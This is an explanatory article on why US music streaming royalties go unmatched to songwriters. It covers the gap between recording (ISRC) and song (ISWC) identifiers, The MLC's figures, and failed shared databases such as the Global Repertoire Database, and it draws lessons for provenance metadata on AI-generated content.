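# What music's unmatched royalties predict about provenance metadata for AI-generated content

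## What are unmatched royalties, and how much money do they hold?

Unmatched royalties are song royalties that streaming services have paid or set aside but that nobody can distribute, because no record links the recording that was played to the underlying song. By the end of 2020, services in the United States had accumulated roughly $400 million of this money, even though the music industry had been numbering its recordings and songs for decades. Companies and governments now want comparable records for AI-generated material and for AI systems themselves. Provenance metadata is information that travels with a file about its origin and later changes. A content credential is a signed record of this kind in the format set by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). An agent identifier is a label or credential that tells others which AI agent is acting and who is responsible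 for it. The question is whether these records will go missing as music's did, and where the comparison does not hold.

### One stream of one song

Someone who plays Fleetwood Mac's "Dreams" on Spotify is using two separate properties. One is the recording, a single fixed performance, which usually belongs to a label or an artist. The other is the musical work, the song as Stevie Nicks wrote it. Musical works belong to songwriters and their publishers. If another band records "Dreams", it creates a second recording of the same work. The new band earns from its own recording, while the owners of the work earn from both.

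Each stream therefore produces one royalty for the recording and another for the work. *Blackbox Checker*, a free tool from Doubly, a company that administers song catalogues, explains that an artist who releases a cover owns the recording, but the songwriting royalties belong to someone else.

The recording royalty reaches the artist through the label or distributor. Songwriters' royalties take a less direct route and come in two parts. Performance-rights organisations such as SESAC collect one part. The other, the mechanical royalty, pays for reproducing the work. Since January 2021, a non-profit called the Mechanical Licensing Collective (The MLC) has collected mechanical royalties in the United States from services that hold its blanket licence, a single licence covering musical works in general. SESAC's *Get Ready for The MLC's Market Share* reminds songwriters that the two royalties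 are separate. The MLC's figures cover only US mechanical royalties, which are part of what songs earn.

A service knows which recordings it played. Every month it sends The MLC a usage report and a payment, and The MLC has to work out which musical work each line of the report contains and who owns that work. The MLC has fairly little time to do this. According to its *Blanket Royalties*, services may report as late as 45 days after a month ends, and The MLC pays about 75 days after the month ends, so royalties from January's streams reach songwriters in mid to late April.

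The International Standard Recording Code (ISRC) identifies a recording, the International Standard Musical Work Code (ISWC) identifies a musical work, and the Interested Party Information number (IPI) identifies a songwriter, composer or publisher. None of these codes contains another, so you can't tell who wrote a song from an ISRC alone. Somebody has to enter in a database which work the recording is a performance of, and who owns what share of that work. Without that entry, the song's owners get nothing when the recording is streamed, even if every code was assigned correctly.

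One song needs many such links. According to Doubly, The MLC matches each service's copy of a recording separately, so the same track on Spotify, Apple Music and Pandora is three records needing three matches. A copy that arrives with a slightly different title or duration, or with no identifier, can go unmatched even when the song is correctly registered. Doubly found one song with 48 unmatched copies across 13 services, worth a little over $1,000 in total. This is a single example from a company with a service to sell.

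Abstract a little from the stream of "Dreams" and the same steps turn up in any system that attributes a thing to its source:

1. Somebody assigns the thing an identifier.
2. Somebody attaches the identifier, either inside the file or in the data that accompanies it.
3. Everyone who handles the file carries the identifier onward through each copy, conversion and delivery.
4. Software at the receiving end reads it.
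5. The recipient looks it up in a registry, meaning a database that connects the identifier with the record or person it stands for.
6. Somebody acts on the answer. The MLC sends a payment; a social platform might show a label, and a website might refuse an agent entry.

Losses along this chain compound. If each of the six steps worked 97% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work about 83% of the time (0.97^6 ≈ 0.83) and lose about one item in six. These numbers are invented, and real failures cluster (a careless distributor probably spoils several steps at once). Still, the system can lose many items even when every participant has a good record.

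### Unmatched, unclaimed and disputed money

People in the music business call all the stuck money the "black box". According to The MLC, the term originally meant a pool that rightsholders could not see, search or measure because whoever held the money did not share the data. The MLC argues that the name no longer fits its own holdings, since its members can now search the data on every unmatched use. The money falls into three groups with different remedies.

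Unmatched royalties, in the definition given in The MLC's *What are unmatched or unclaimed royalties?*, come from uses of a recording that The MLC has not yet connected to any musical work in its database. Unclaimed royalties come from uses that it has connected to a work, some of whose ownership nobody has claimed. If members have claimed 80 percent of a song, the money for the other 20 percent is unclaimed. (The statutory phrase "unclaimed accrued royalties", which also heads one of The MLC's dashboards, covers both groups at once and causes a good deal of confusion.)

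The third group is disputed money, which until 2026 The MLC described as "held" or "on hold." This money is matched to a work and has claimants, but an ownership dispute, a legal hold, or claims totaling more than 100 percent prevents payment. Operating Record, a newsletter whose author builds royalty-settlement software, cites an example from a 2021 US Copyright Office report in which the claimed shares of a song added up to 175 percent.

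For all three groups, the process fails late in the six steps. The lookup finds no work for unmatched money, a work whose entry lacks an owner for unclaimed money, and a work whose entry has too many owners for disputed money. Better identifiers inside the file would help mainly with unmatched money.

### The money from 2007 to 2020

Three different totals circulate for the years before The MLC began work, each correct for its date. In February 2021, twenty services transferred $424,384,787 that they had been unable to pay out, in exchange for protection from certain infringement claims under the law that created The MLC. The transfer came with more than 1,800 data files containing over nine billion lines, according to The MLC's announcement, *The Mechanical Licensing Collective Receives $424 Million in Historical Unmatched Royalties*.

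The services then corrected their figures, which The MLC's *Historical Royalties* (2026) breaks down by company. Apple added $2.4 million and Amazon $1.6 million, Spotify reduced its figure by $2.3 million, and a twenty-first service, Trebel, added $108,557. Across all services, the total rose by $2.5 million to $426.9 million.

The third figure, $397.3 million, is lower because royalty rates changed. The Copyright Royalty Board, the federal panel that sets these rates, did not settle the 2018 to 2022 rates until August 2023, after long legal appeals. The MLC's *Adjustments to Phonorecords III Royalties* explains that most services had calculated their 2021 transfers using rates from an earlier decision, which a court had since set aside. Under the final rates, several of them owed less. Apple's total dropped by $17.4 million and Amazon's by $7.7 million, while Pandora's rose by $2.8 million.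 The adjustments shrank the pool by $29.6 million without matching any songs, so the fall from $427 million to $397 million is not evidence that matching improved.

Apple and Spotify account for about three quarters of the final amount. A small app called Pacemaker accounts for the least, $277.73.

The amount that went unmatched in those years was probably more than $397 million, because that figure covers only the services that chose to make a transfer. It also leaves out money that Spotify had already paid to copyright owners in settlements, because Spotify transferred only its estimate of what remained. That estimate was too low for the period before 2013. By November 2026 The MLC had matched and paid more of Spotify's royalties from that period than Spotify had transferred for it, so The MLC's dashboard shows a distribution rate above 100 percent.

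Nearly $236 million of the historical royalties, or a little over 59 percent, had reached their owners by May 2026, according to The MLC's *May 2026 Historical Royalties Update* (2026). That left about $161 million. The share that had reached owners was over 97 percent for the period up to 2012, over 56 percent for 2013 to 2017 and nearly 60 percent for 2018 to 2020.

Payments have slowed sharply. The MLC had distributed more than $150 million of the historical money by September 2024 and more than $225 million a year later, but the following eight months added only about $11 million, and the July 2026 payment was $615,000. Payments slowed partly because the MLC had by then made its first pass through nearly all the old data, one service after another, and only repeat attempts remained. But the royalties left after a first pass are also the hardest to match, and these figures give no reason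 to expect that the last $161 million will be paid out as quickly as the first $236 million.

The old total is still reported as current. Houghton (2026), in *ARTISTS*, an article published by the music-trade site Hypebot in November, told musicians that The MLC "currently holds over $424 million" in unmatched royalties and would soon divide it by market share. That was the total in February 2021, before the repricing and any payments. The distributions planned for 2027 will also begin with different money, which is left over from streams in January 2021.

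### The money since 2021

The amounts are larger for use since January 2021. The MLC's *2025 Annual Royalty Recap* put the total still pending in February 2026 at $614.9 million. Operating Record gives the corresponding figures from the previous year's recap for comparison.

| Royalties pending, for use since 2021 | End of 2024 | February 2026 | Share of all royalties processed, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
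| Unmatched | $273.8 million | $328.2 million | 7.8% |
| Unclaimed | $225.2 million | $260.5 million | 6.2% |
| Held or in dispute | $20.8 million | $26.2 million | 0.6% |
| Total | $519.8 million | $614.9 million | 14.6% |

Over the same period, The MLC's overall match rate rose from over 90 percent after the September 2024 distribution (The MLC, 2024) to nearly 92 percent a year later (The MLC, 2025) and above 92 percent in 2026. The total of unpaid money can grow even as the match rate rises, because new royalties keep arriving. The MLC processed $943.1 million in 2025 alone, and even a small unpaid fraction of that is a large sum.

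The unpaid balance was still growing in 2026, according to the monthly reports. About $63 million of newly collected royalties went unpaid in the May, June and July distributions. In the same months, The MLC released $30.6 million of older money by checking its unpaid records against newly registered songs, which it calls reprocessing. The MLC's *June 2026 Member Updates* (2026) reports the largest part of that, $13.8 million. Before later adjustments, the balance rose by about $32 million over the three months. Later in 2026, Doubly's tool displayed $656 million in unmatched and unclaimed royalties, compared with $588.7 million for those two groups in February. That total is plausible given the growth, but Doubly does not break it down and uses it to advertise its services, so the February figures are better to cite.

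The two pots together held roughly $780 million at the start of 2026. The MLC's *January 2026 Member Newsletter* (2026) reported that a little over $229 million of the historical money had been paid out, which leaves about $168 million. The other pot held $614.9 million. For comparison, by September The MLC had distributed more than $4.2 billion since it began.

Worldwide totals are much less reliable. Dae Bogan Music's *The Elephant In The Room* (2016), a survey of undistributed royalties, noted that some funds let musicians search for their names but that the biggest ones had no public database, so an outsider adding up the world's unpaid royalties would have had to guess at the largest amounts. A figure of $2.5 billion sometimes appears, but it is best left out of any argument because no ledgers support it. It is also easy to confuse with the nearly $2.5 billion that The MLC announced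 in October 2024 it had *paid out*.

### What a 92 percent match rate counts

A match rate of 92 percent sounds as if The MLC had identified 92 of every 100 recordings. It measures money. In The MLC's *May 2026 Royalty Distribution Recap* (2026), for instance, the first-pass rate of just over 83 percent is a share of "the total royalty pools", which came to $77.1 million that month. There are two ways of calculating such a rate:

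- by value: royalties from matched recordings ÷ royalties from all recordings
- by count: number of matched recordings ÷ number of all recordings

Match rates by value and by count can differ enormously when a few recordings earn most of the money. If five of a service's 100 recordings earn 92 percent of the royalties, matching only those five gives a match rate of 92 percent by value and 5 percent by count. Matching only the other 95 gives 8 percent by value and 95 percent by count. A rate by value therefore puts almost no limit on how many recordings are unmatched. The example is hypothetical, and its 5 percent is not an estimate of The MLC's rate by count.

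For royalties, weighting by value is reasonable because the harm from a missing link is unpaid money. A link worth $10,000 deserves more attention than one worth $20, although a songwriter whose whole catalogue is among the 95 may disagree.

The weighting can mislead when the most harmful items aren't the most popular. Suppose the hundred items are audio clips, weighted by plays instead of royalties. A platform could label the five most popular clips, report 92 percent coverage, and miss a cloned voice that one accounts clerk hears once before wiring money to a thief. A forged document in a court case may be seen by only a dozen people. Anyone reporting a coverage figure for provenance metadata therefore needs to say whether it counts files, views, or something closer to the damage a missing label could do.

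Some matched royalties also go unpaid. Of the $77.1 million reported for May 2026, $12.9 million was unmatched, another $5.2 million belonged to unclaimed shares and $1.1 million was in dispute. Owners received $56.5 million through The MLC, and direct licences between services and rightsholders covered a further $1.5 million. So The MLC matched about 83 percent of the money, and about 75 percent reached an owner. By the same calculation, only about 85 percent of the money in the cumulative February figures was paid or otherwise settled, although just 7.8 percent was unmatched. Content credentials may well show a similar gap between the share of files with a readable credential and the share where a viewer learns anything from it.

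The 92 percent match rate comes after years of repeated attempts, and the rate on the first attempt has hardly changed. It averaged 84.1 percent for 2024, according to Operating Record, and 85 percent for 2025. In 2026 it was just over 83 percent in May, and The MLC's *July 2026 Member Newsletter* (2026) gives nearly 83 percent for July, though two months are too few to show a trend. The MLC's database grew from 42 million works to more than 50 million between the autumns of 2024 and 2025, which might have been expected to raise the first-attempt rate. Possibly the supply of new, badly documented recordings is growing about as fast.

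The improvement comes from reprocessing older royalties, which by February 2026 had released about $205 million for the distributions of 2021 to 2024. Match rates for the 2021 and 2022 periods have risen to between 93 and 95 percent. A songwriter who is paid three years late has lost time but still gets the money, and The MLC adds interest to the historical royalties. Readers who see an unlabelled fake need the label while they are looking at it, so the closest musical equivalent is the initial match rate of 83 percent.

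### Matches to the wrong song

All of these rates count a link as a success even if it points to the wrong song, and some links do. Hypebot's *Even the Biggest Songs in History Have Metadata Problems* (2026) describes a white paper from AIMi Labs, a company that uses AI to investigate music rights. AIMi Labs looked up 111 tracks from ten of the best-selling albums of all time in The MLC's public data. The records were excellent by the usual measures, since all 111 tracks were registered and the recorded shares accounted for an average of 99.3 percent of ownership. But 56 of the tracks were linked to more than one musical-work record.

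Some recordings were plainly linked to the wrong songs. Fleetwood Mac's "Don't Stop" had a correct link to Christine McVie's song of that name and wrong ones to Journey's "Don't Stop Believin'" and Queen's "Don't Stop Me Now". The database also connected "Dreams" with eight works besides Stevie Nicks's. Michael Jackson's "The Lady in My Life" was linked to "Thriller", a different song by the same writer, Rod Temperton. The "Don't Stop" errors seem to come from matching similar titles, and the Temperton error could come from matching the writer's name, but the published results do not establish either cause.

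Some of the 56 tracks may not be errors, because a remix or adaptation can legitimately have its own registration. AIMi Labs classed them as needing further investigation. It could not tell whether any money had been misdirected, since The MLC does not publish individual payments. Ten famous albums are also a poor sample of recorded music, and AIMi Labs has an interest in the subject because it plans to launch a catalogue-auditing service for songwriters, which Hypebot describes as free, by the end of 2026. The specific mislinked songs are good evidence that wrong matches exist, even among records that large publishers have strong reasons to check, but the 50 percent figure is very weak evidence of how common they are.

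Wrong matches are harder to find than missing ones. An unmatched royalty stays in a pool that The MLC counts, publishes and lets its members search. A royalty matched to the wrong song can leave that pool, raise the match rate and go to somebody else, and the rightful owner has to notice that a payment, possibly a small one, is missing. A provenance record that names the wrong source would also raise a coverage statistic, and a viewer would have less reason to question it than a file with no record.

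Payments to individual members can also be wrong when the totals are correct. In mid-2026 The MLC discovered that its system had misallocated certain rate adjustments among Spotify's and Apple's subscription offerings. The total it processed for each company was correct, but some members had received too much and others too little.

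## Why did music's identifiers fail to connect songs with their owners?

Both of music's main codes are decades old. The International Organization for Standardization published the standard for the ISRC, which identifies recordings, in 1986. The first ISWC, which identifies a song, went to ABBA's "Dancing Queen" in 1995, according to *What is an ISWC?*, a help page from GEMA, the German collecting society for songwriters. (A collecting society licenses music for many owners and pays them the proceeds.) Today nearly every recording reaches streaming services with an ISRC, but almost none arrives with its song's ISWC.

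The most detailed evidence on why the identifiers failed comes from Britain. Dennis Collopy's *Music Streaming Metadata Mapping Report* (2026) follows the data about recordings and songs as it passes from company to company. The UK's Intellectual Property Office commissioned the work from Collopy, a researcher and former music publisher, to support an industry group that is trying to measure and improve this data. His team held interviews and small workshops, took written submissions, and collected figures from 28 organisations: five music publishers, six record labels, seven collecting societies, five distributors and five streaming services.

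The Intellectual Property Office's *Executive Summary* (2026) lists several gaps in participation. Few self-releasing artists, especially younger ones, took part. One major aggregator, a company that delivers independent artists' music to streaming services in bulk, did not take part. Some large streaming services and publishing administrators were also missing, so the team relied partly on what their competitors said about them. The aggregator's absence probably affects the distributors' figures most, and those figures might look worse if it were included. It affects the streaming services' figures less, because those services presumably receive the aggregator's recordings along with everyone else's.

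Some of the evidence may also be older than the publication date suggests, since Complete Music Update's *IPO seeks industry and music-maker input on music metadata study* (2023) reported that the study was already inviting contributions. Only three to six organisations supplied figures in each group (four of the collecting societies represent songwriters and three represent performers and labels), so either end of a range can come from a single respondent.

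### Two codes on different timetables

Once a label has a prefix and a range of numbers from a national agency, it can create an ISRC in minutes without asking anyone. According to the *International Standard Recording Code (ISRC) Handbook* (2021) from IFPI, the international trade body for record companies, the label joins its prefix to two digits for the year and an unused five-digit number. It stores the code with the recording's title, version, main artist, duration, type (audio or video) and date of first publication. None of the required fields identifies a songwriter or a song. Artists without a prefix can get codes from a distributor that has permission to assign them.

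Getting an ISWC involves more people. CISAC, the international confederation of songwriters' societies, keeps the central registry, and local agencies (usually collecting societies) handle the applications. An agency may allocate a code only after it has uniquely identified every creator of the work. The application must include the song's title and each creator's role and IPI number, and at least one creator must belong to the agency that handles it. GEMA warns that a song gets no ISWC at first if one of its co-writers belongs to no society.

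Music Plus' *The New ISWC* says a song needs only a title, its creators and their numbers to get a code, so writers do not formally have to agree their shares first. But creators told Collopy's team that co-writers often leave their shares and other details unsettled when they finish a song, which delays registration and every identifier that depends on it. Publishers reported that charting songs have more writers than average, so the songs likely to earn the most also tend to have the most people to identify.

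For a typical release, events happen in roughly this order:

1. The label finishes the recording and assigns an ISRC.
2. The label or its distributor delivers the recording to streaming services, with the ISRC and whatever writer names the artist supplied.
3. The recording goes live, and the services begin counting plays against the ISRC.
4. The writers and their publishers settle who wrote what, and somebody registers the song.
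5. The song receives an ISWC.
6. A collecting society learns of the recording, often from a streaming service's report, and tries to work out which song it contains.

The ISRC rules do not require anyone to add the ISWC to the original delivery once it exists. Distributors told the researchers that only 5 percent of recordings needed their contributor details updated after delivery. Distributors send little songwriter data in the first place, so the low figure more likely means that few people go back to update the details than that the details were right.

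The slow part of getting an ISWC is now collecting every writer's name and number, which a publisher needs before it can apply. The software adds little delay. Since 2020 one central system has issued all ISWCs, and a publisher that has signed up for a fast-track service can get a code for a new song within 24 hours, even before it registers the work, according to *Are you using the rapid ISWC allocation service?* from PRS for Music, the British songwriters' society.

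### How many recordings arrive with a link

Almost all recordings reached the streaming services with an ISRC, although one service put the share at 85.4 percent. Fewer than 0.1 percent arrived mapped to an ISWC. Between 40 percent and nearly all recordings came with writers' names, depending on the service. But names are much weaker evidence than identifying numbers, and one service received creator identifiers for only 0.22 percent of recordings.

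A lack of codes doesn't explain the missing link, since one songwriters' society had an ISWC for 87 percent of the works in its database. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.1 percent, because a society's database holds registered songs, while a streaming service holds everything anyone uploads, including many recordings of unregistered songs. Still, the gap is so wide that large numbers of recordings must arrive without a code that already exists elsewhere.

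The 0.1 percent figure counts recordings whether or not anyone played them, and 82 percent had no streaming activity, so most of the missing links have not yet cost anybody money. Among recordings that people did play, 20 percent lacked writer information, which is probably a better guide to harm. The 0.1 percent figure also describes recordings on arrival. Societies and services make many links later, and the summary gives match rates between the two codes of 0 to 85 percent, depending on the source. The MLC's 92 percent match rate by value is also measured after delivery. The 0.1 percent figure therefore shows how much of the linking the industry leaves until after delivery, when somebody has to reconstruct it from titles and names.

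Publishers' records show the same gap. One publisher included an ISRC in only 10 percent of its song registrations. Publishers held full IPI data on the writers for 75 to 100 percent of the works they controlled alone, but for only 30 to 40 percent of the works they controlled in part. The publishers and the numbering system are the same in both groups, but some writers in the second group are signed to someone else.

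### Who knows what on release day

The findings by sector in the Intellectual Property Office's summary show that each company in the chain knows only part of the information needed for a complete record.

| Party | Knows at first hand | Often lacks when a recording comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Record label | The recording and its ISRC | Writers' IPI numbers, the ISWC |
| Publisher | Its own writers | The ISRC, details of writers signed elsewhere |
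| Songwriters' collecting society | Registered songs and their ISWCs | Any knowledge of the new recording |
| Distributor | What labels and artists enter | Writers' IPI numbers, the ISWC |
| Streaming service | The audio, the ISRC, the number of plays | Access to the ISWC and IPI databases |

Streaming services ask for song data from the companies that deliver recordings to them. But labels told the researchers that they have no authoritative information about songs beyond what the artist gives them, and that they worried about pressure to supply more. A label that fills in a required field from an artist's recollection may send the wrong name, even if the entry passes the service's software checks. Publishers have better information about songs, but they are outside the supply chain for recordings. They also have no process for checking another publisher's registration of a song they share.

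Names are a poor substitute for the missing numbers. Lyons, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Music 2025*, an earlier study for the same government office, noted that databases might record one songwriter as Elton John, E. John or John Elton. A person can see that these are the same songwriter, but matching software has to be set to allow a certain amount of variation, and allowing too much produces wrong matches like the one described above for "Don't Stop".

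### Duplicate and reassigned codes

In principle, each recording keeps one ISRC for life, even if an owner sells or licenses the recording or converts it to another file format. A live version, a remix or an edit that mutes the swearing needs a new code. Before assigning a code, an authorised distributor must get the client's assurance that the recording does not already have one.

Lyons and colleagues found that a small label moving to a new distributor had little control over whether the distributor kept the old codes or issued new ones. If it issued new ones, the label's past sales and reputation did not carry over to them. Nobody policed the rules, and an industry expert told them that the ease of assigning ISRCs, once the system's strength, had become its weakness. Distributors still issue new codes, according to research by the EU-funded project Open Music Europe that Kluwer Copyright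 Blog's *Copyright's critical mess* summarises.

Streaming services reported duplicate ISRCs at rates from 4.5 to 23 percent, but those figures may mix two errors, one recording with several codes and one code on several recordings. Collecting societies for performers and labels reported more specifically that between 4 and 11 percent of recordings had more than one ISRC. One of their datasets covered about five million recordings. The 23 percent figure is not a loss rate, because the writers still get paid if both codes lead to the right song.

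Duplicate entries sometimes do stop payments. In his foreword to *Music 2025*, Peter Jenner, a former manager of the singer Billy Bragg, recalls that a collecting society suspended Bragg's payments after its system found two entries with different ISRCs for what it treated as the same title. The system attributed the conflict to Bragg. The problem lasted until he and Jenner looked at the account, mostly out of curiosity.

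A complete central registry would make duplicates easier to catch, but those who assign codes don't have to submit the recordings' details to a registry. IFPI requires the label to keep the details in its own systems and only encourages wider sharing. IFPI offers a public search tool, but the Kluwer article found signs that it was incomplete, particularly for lesser-known independent music.

Two months after Collopy's report, IFPI (2026) announced a service that assigns ISRCs automatically. It first checks whether the recording already has a code in a dataset run by SoundExchange, a US collecting society for recordings, which should prevent some duplicates. But labels with their own prefixes can still assign codes themselves, and the announcement does not mention songs or ISWCs.

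### Why self-releasing artists leave fields blank

Most new recordings now come from outside the major record companies. The data firm Luminate counted an average of 106,000 new ISRCs delivered to streaming services each day in 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks*. The three majors and their distribution arms delivered 3.8 percent of them, down from 8 percent a year earlier.

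Many of the rest come through aggregators that let anyone upload music with minimal checks on the data. Distributors told Collopy's team that writer information and ISWCs were not mandatory. Distributors had songwriter credits for between 33 and 100 percent of their catalogues, but almost none supplied writers' IPI numbers or ISWCs. The major aggregator that did not take part in the study might have widened that range.

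Artists have little reason to provide better metadata. Most recordings are never played, so finding a co-writer's IPI number usually earns an artist nothing, and the artist can't know in advance which songs will be exceptions. Artists may also not notice when songwriting royalties are missing, because those who leave the songwriter field blank still receive recording royalties through the distributor. They may assume from those payments that nothing is wrong, and may not know where to look for the missing money.

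### Which faults persisted from 2019 to 2026

*Music 2025*, which drew on interviews with more than 50 people across the industry, had already described nearly every fault reported in the 2026 findings. Recordings came out before their songs had an ISWC. Distributors and labels issued duplicate ISRCs, and no central body reconciled them. Artists paid little attention to data until a song became popular, and by then the details were harder to recover.

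Some of the agreement between the two studies is unsurprising, because Collopy was an author of both and both relied heavily on interviews. The 2026 figures add a sense of scale that the earlier interviews could not provide. The Open Music Europe research separately supports the point about reassigned codes.

The ISWC system did improve in between. Before 2020, collecting societies assigned codes from their own local ranges, so a song whose writers belonged to different societies could end up with two. Central assignment dealt with that, and CISAC can now merge codes that societies issued separately by mistake. Publishers can also check their catalogues against the central registry. These changes make it faster to get a code and more likely that a song has only one, but they do much less to get the code to the label before release. Judging by the services' 0.1 percent, it probably seldom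 gets there.

It is less clear who can access the identifiers. In 2019, outsiders could look up ISWCs only in small numbers through a web page. CISAC now lists digital platforms among the users of its registry's public information, but streaming services told Collopy's team they had no access to the ISWC and IPI databases. Both statements could be true if a service can look up one song at a time but can't check millions of recordings in bulk.

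Lyons and colleagues recommended that nobody allocate an ISRC without a linked ISWC, but the industry has not adopted this rule. Applied strictly, it would have made labels hold back a recording until every co-writer had an IPI number, and labels usually release recordings before the writers agree on the data. A missing link would then have delayed the label's release instead of the songwriter's payment.

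### One song, two writers and six codes

Suppose Ruth and Tom write a song called "Tin Weather". Ruth has a publisher and an IPI number. Tom sings the song and releases it himself, and he has never joined a collecting society. Neither is careless by the standards of the music business.

1. Tom uploads the studio recording through a distributor, which assigns an ISRC the same afternoon. The form has an optional field for songwriters, and he skips it. The distributor could have caught this by making the field compulsory.

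2. Ruth's publisher applies for an ISWC and can't get one, because Tom has no IPI number. It registers Ruth's half of the song anyway, without an ISRC, since nobody has sent it one. The link has now failed to form. The streaming service has a recording with no song, and the collecting society has a song with no recording. Ruth and Tom could have put this right between them with one email.

3. Tom releases a live version and an edit without the swearing. Each correctly gets its own ISRC, so three recordings now need links to one song. The distributor can see that the titles are nearly the same, but it has no song record to attach them to.

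4. Months later Tom joins a society and receives an IPI number, and the song gets its ISWC. Ruth's publisher comes across the studio version online and adds its ISRC to the registration. Royalties for that version start to arrive. The other two recordings stay unmatched unless software connects them by title. The publisher could have found them by searching for Tom's other releases.

5. Tom moves to a cheaper distributor. He ticks a box to say that his recordings have no existing codes, and the new distributor issues three more. The only good link now leads to a code that has dropped out of the streaming services' reports. Tom could have copied the old codes from his previous account. The streaming service could have noticed too, because it has received the same audio twice.

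The song now has three recordings and six ISRCs, but only one ISRC is linked to the song, and that code is no longer in use. Doubly says The MLC has to match each streaming service's copy separately. If so, and if the recordings are each on three streaming services, nine current copies have no ISRC link to the song. Matching by title and artist would probably recover some of them, but would likely miss the live version, which has a venue in its title and a different running time.

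Ruth has the most reason to notice a problem but the least information. Her royalties fall after Tom changes distributor, but royalties also fall when people stop listening. To tell the difference, she would have to compare her statement with the number of plays, and then with the codes in Tom's account.

Nobody else's records look wrong. Each distributor has three valid ISRCs with the required details, and the society has a complete record of the song, with two identified writers and an ISWC. A check of any one database for missing or malformed codes would find nothing to fix, because the fault shows up only when somebody compares the databases. An interviewee in *Music 2025* described a real case in which two half-filled records of one song sat in a file, each containing the half that the other lacked, and no money was paid on either.

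### Where the link does hold

A company that controls both a recording and its song can often connect them without outside help. Lyons and colleagues noted that in 2019, Warner could match Led Zeppelin's recordings to their songs within its own systems. The same two coding systems covered Ed Sheeran's music, but Warner had his recordings and Sony had his songs, so linking them required data from both companies.

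The publishers' IPI data was also good where one publisher held all the rights and poor where several shared them. Missing codes did cause some harm. Tom's lack of an IPI number delayed the ISWC for "Tin Weather", and the society with ISWCs for 87 percent of its works lacked them for the rest. But giving every song and writer a number would still have left Sheeran's recordings in one company's database and his songs in another's. Music's identifiers failed more because records held by different parties were poorly linked than because codes were missing.

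## What has been tried to repair the records, and what worked?

When each company holds only part of the record, the natural repair is a single shared database, and the music industry has tried several times to build one. Collecting societies in Europe and North America set up the International Music Joint Venture in 2000, and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, began a rights database in 2011. Neither succeeded, as Senftleben, Margoni and colleagues recount in *Ensuring the Visibility and Accessibility of European Creative Content* (2021). The best-known attempt, the Global Repertoire Database (GRD), collapsed in 2014 after its backers spent about £8 million. The United States later achieved by law some of what the GRD's backers could not agree to do voluntarily.

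### The Global Repertoire Database

The Global Repertoire Database (GRD) grew out of meetings that Neelie Kroes, then the European competition commissioner, began in September 2008 to discuss the legal and administrative obstacles to distributing music online. The participants wanted one accurate source on songs, their owners and who could license them. WIPO's *Global Repertoire Database* (2011), a presentation by Mark Isherwood, lists EMI, Universal, Google, Apple's iTunes and the songwriters' societies of Britain, Sweden and France as backers that helped design the system. The project also consulted Sony/ATV, Warner Chappell, Amazon and Spotify. The consulting firm Deloitte managed the work, and its *Global Repertoire Database* reports that the firm engaged more than 450 people from over 80 organisations.

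Under the plan, an owner would register a song once instead of separately in each territory, and everyone would work from the same entry. Cusic (2013) reported in *Global Repertoire Database at MIDEM This Year It Is Real* that the GRD would refer ownership disputes back to the rights owners rather than settle them, and that it should be running in 2014.

In July of that year the trade magazine Music Week reported that the collecting societies had scrapped the project after disagreeing over funding. The project had already spent £8 million of publishers' and songwriters' money. Music Ally named six societies that had withdrawn future funding, including ASCAP in the United States, SACEM in France and PRS for Music in Britain. The publishers' international confederation still hoped to build a "lite" version, but the big publishers and societies were not taking part, according to Complete Music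 Update's *Industry faces new copyright data challenge following collapse of GRD* (2014).

The GRD covered only songs, so even a finished version would not have contained the link between recordings and songs that unmatched royalties lack. Cooke (2015) pointed out in *The music industry's big copyright data problem* that the industry would have needed a separate project for recordings and then another to connect the two, and he thought connecting them was possibly the most important part. The GRD could have reduced unclaimed and disputed royalties by showing who owned each share of a song, but it would have helped much less with a recording that nobody had connected to a song.

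### Why the societies withdrew

The project was expensive, though probably not too expensive for the savings it promised. Milosic's *The Failure Of The Global Repertoire Database* puts the set-up cost at €23 million to €32 million and the running cost at €6.4 million to €11.6 million a year. The planners expected to save 0.7 to 1 percent of annual global royalty revenue. At the highest running cost and the lowest saving, the database would have covered its running costs once it handled about €1.7 billion of royalties a year (11.6 million ÷ 0.007). Two societies the size of today's PRS for Music, which collected £1.08 billion in 2023, would exceed that. The savings estimate was the project's own and may have been optimistic. But the societies were to pay most of the set-up cost, while the savings would be spread across the whole industry, so they had reason to dispute how the cost was shared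 even if the total was reasonable.

Some of them also had alternatives. Music Ally noted that several rival projects were already under way when the GRD collapsed. By the end of 2015 the British, Swedish and German societies were sharing a regional database through a joint venture called ICE, which had been the GRD's technology supplier. These societies were evidently willing to pay for a shared database. A regional database is smaller and easier to finish, and its members also keep control of it.

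Control over data also mattered to American collecting societies. Citing confidentiality concerns, ASCAP and its rival BMI said they had no plans to make all their data public, according to the US Copyright Office's *Copyright and the Music Marketplace* (2015). Milosic suggests that the GRD's members may have disagreed about who would run the database.

The harshest explanation is that the societies had an income to protect. Cooke (2014), in *As the GRD runs aground, what next?*, argued that with a working GRD, a streaming service could calculate every payment itself and pay the owners directly, leaving the societies with less to do. He thought relying on them as the main funders may have been unwise.

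It is plausible that some societies sank the project to protect their fees, but the evidence is thin. Cooke attributes the suspicion to "cynics" and Milosic to unnamed sources. The societies were mostly non-profits, and they had supported the project for years before leaving it. PRS for Music said in its *Statement on the GRD* that it was disappointed and still wanted a single place to register songs. The reports fit a dispute about who should pay, made worse by doubts about who would be in charge.

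### Registries, volunteers and blockchains

Balázs Bodó, in *The political economy of the open music metadata ecosystem* (2026), sorts attempts to repair the records into three groups: central registries run by institutions such as collecting societies, open databases built by volunteers, and blockchain projects. None of them, including the GRD, has produced an authoritative worldwide database that includes rights. Bodó argues that this is because rights data is the hardest music metadata to produce and maintain. It describes relationships that differ between countries and keep changing, and copyright law and licensing split those relationships among many intermediaries.

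Volunteers have done well with facts they can see. Record labels' representatives told the US Copyright Office that people could generally find out who owned a recording from its packaging or from sites such as Discogs, a volunteer database. But ownership of the song itself depends on private contracts that the parties can renegotiate. A volunteer can copy Stevie Nicks's writing credit for "Dreams" from a record sleeve, but the sleeve doesn't show who collects her share in Germany this year.

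Blockchain seemed to resolve the dispute over control, because it is a ledger shared across many computers that no single organisation controls. In 2017 ASCAP, SACEM and PRS for Music, which had all pulled out of the GRD, started work on a blockchain prototype to link ISRCs with ISWCs. Music Business Journal's *Expanding The Mechanical Licensing Collective* (2022) later proposed a global ledger of credits and ownership that anyone could consult.

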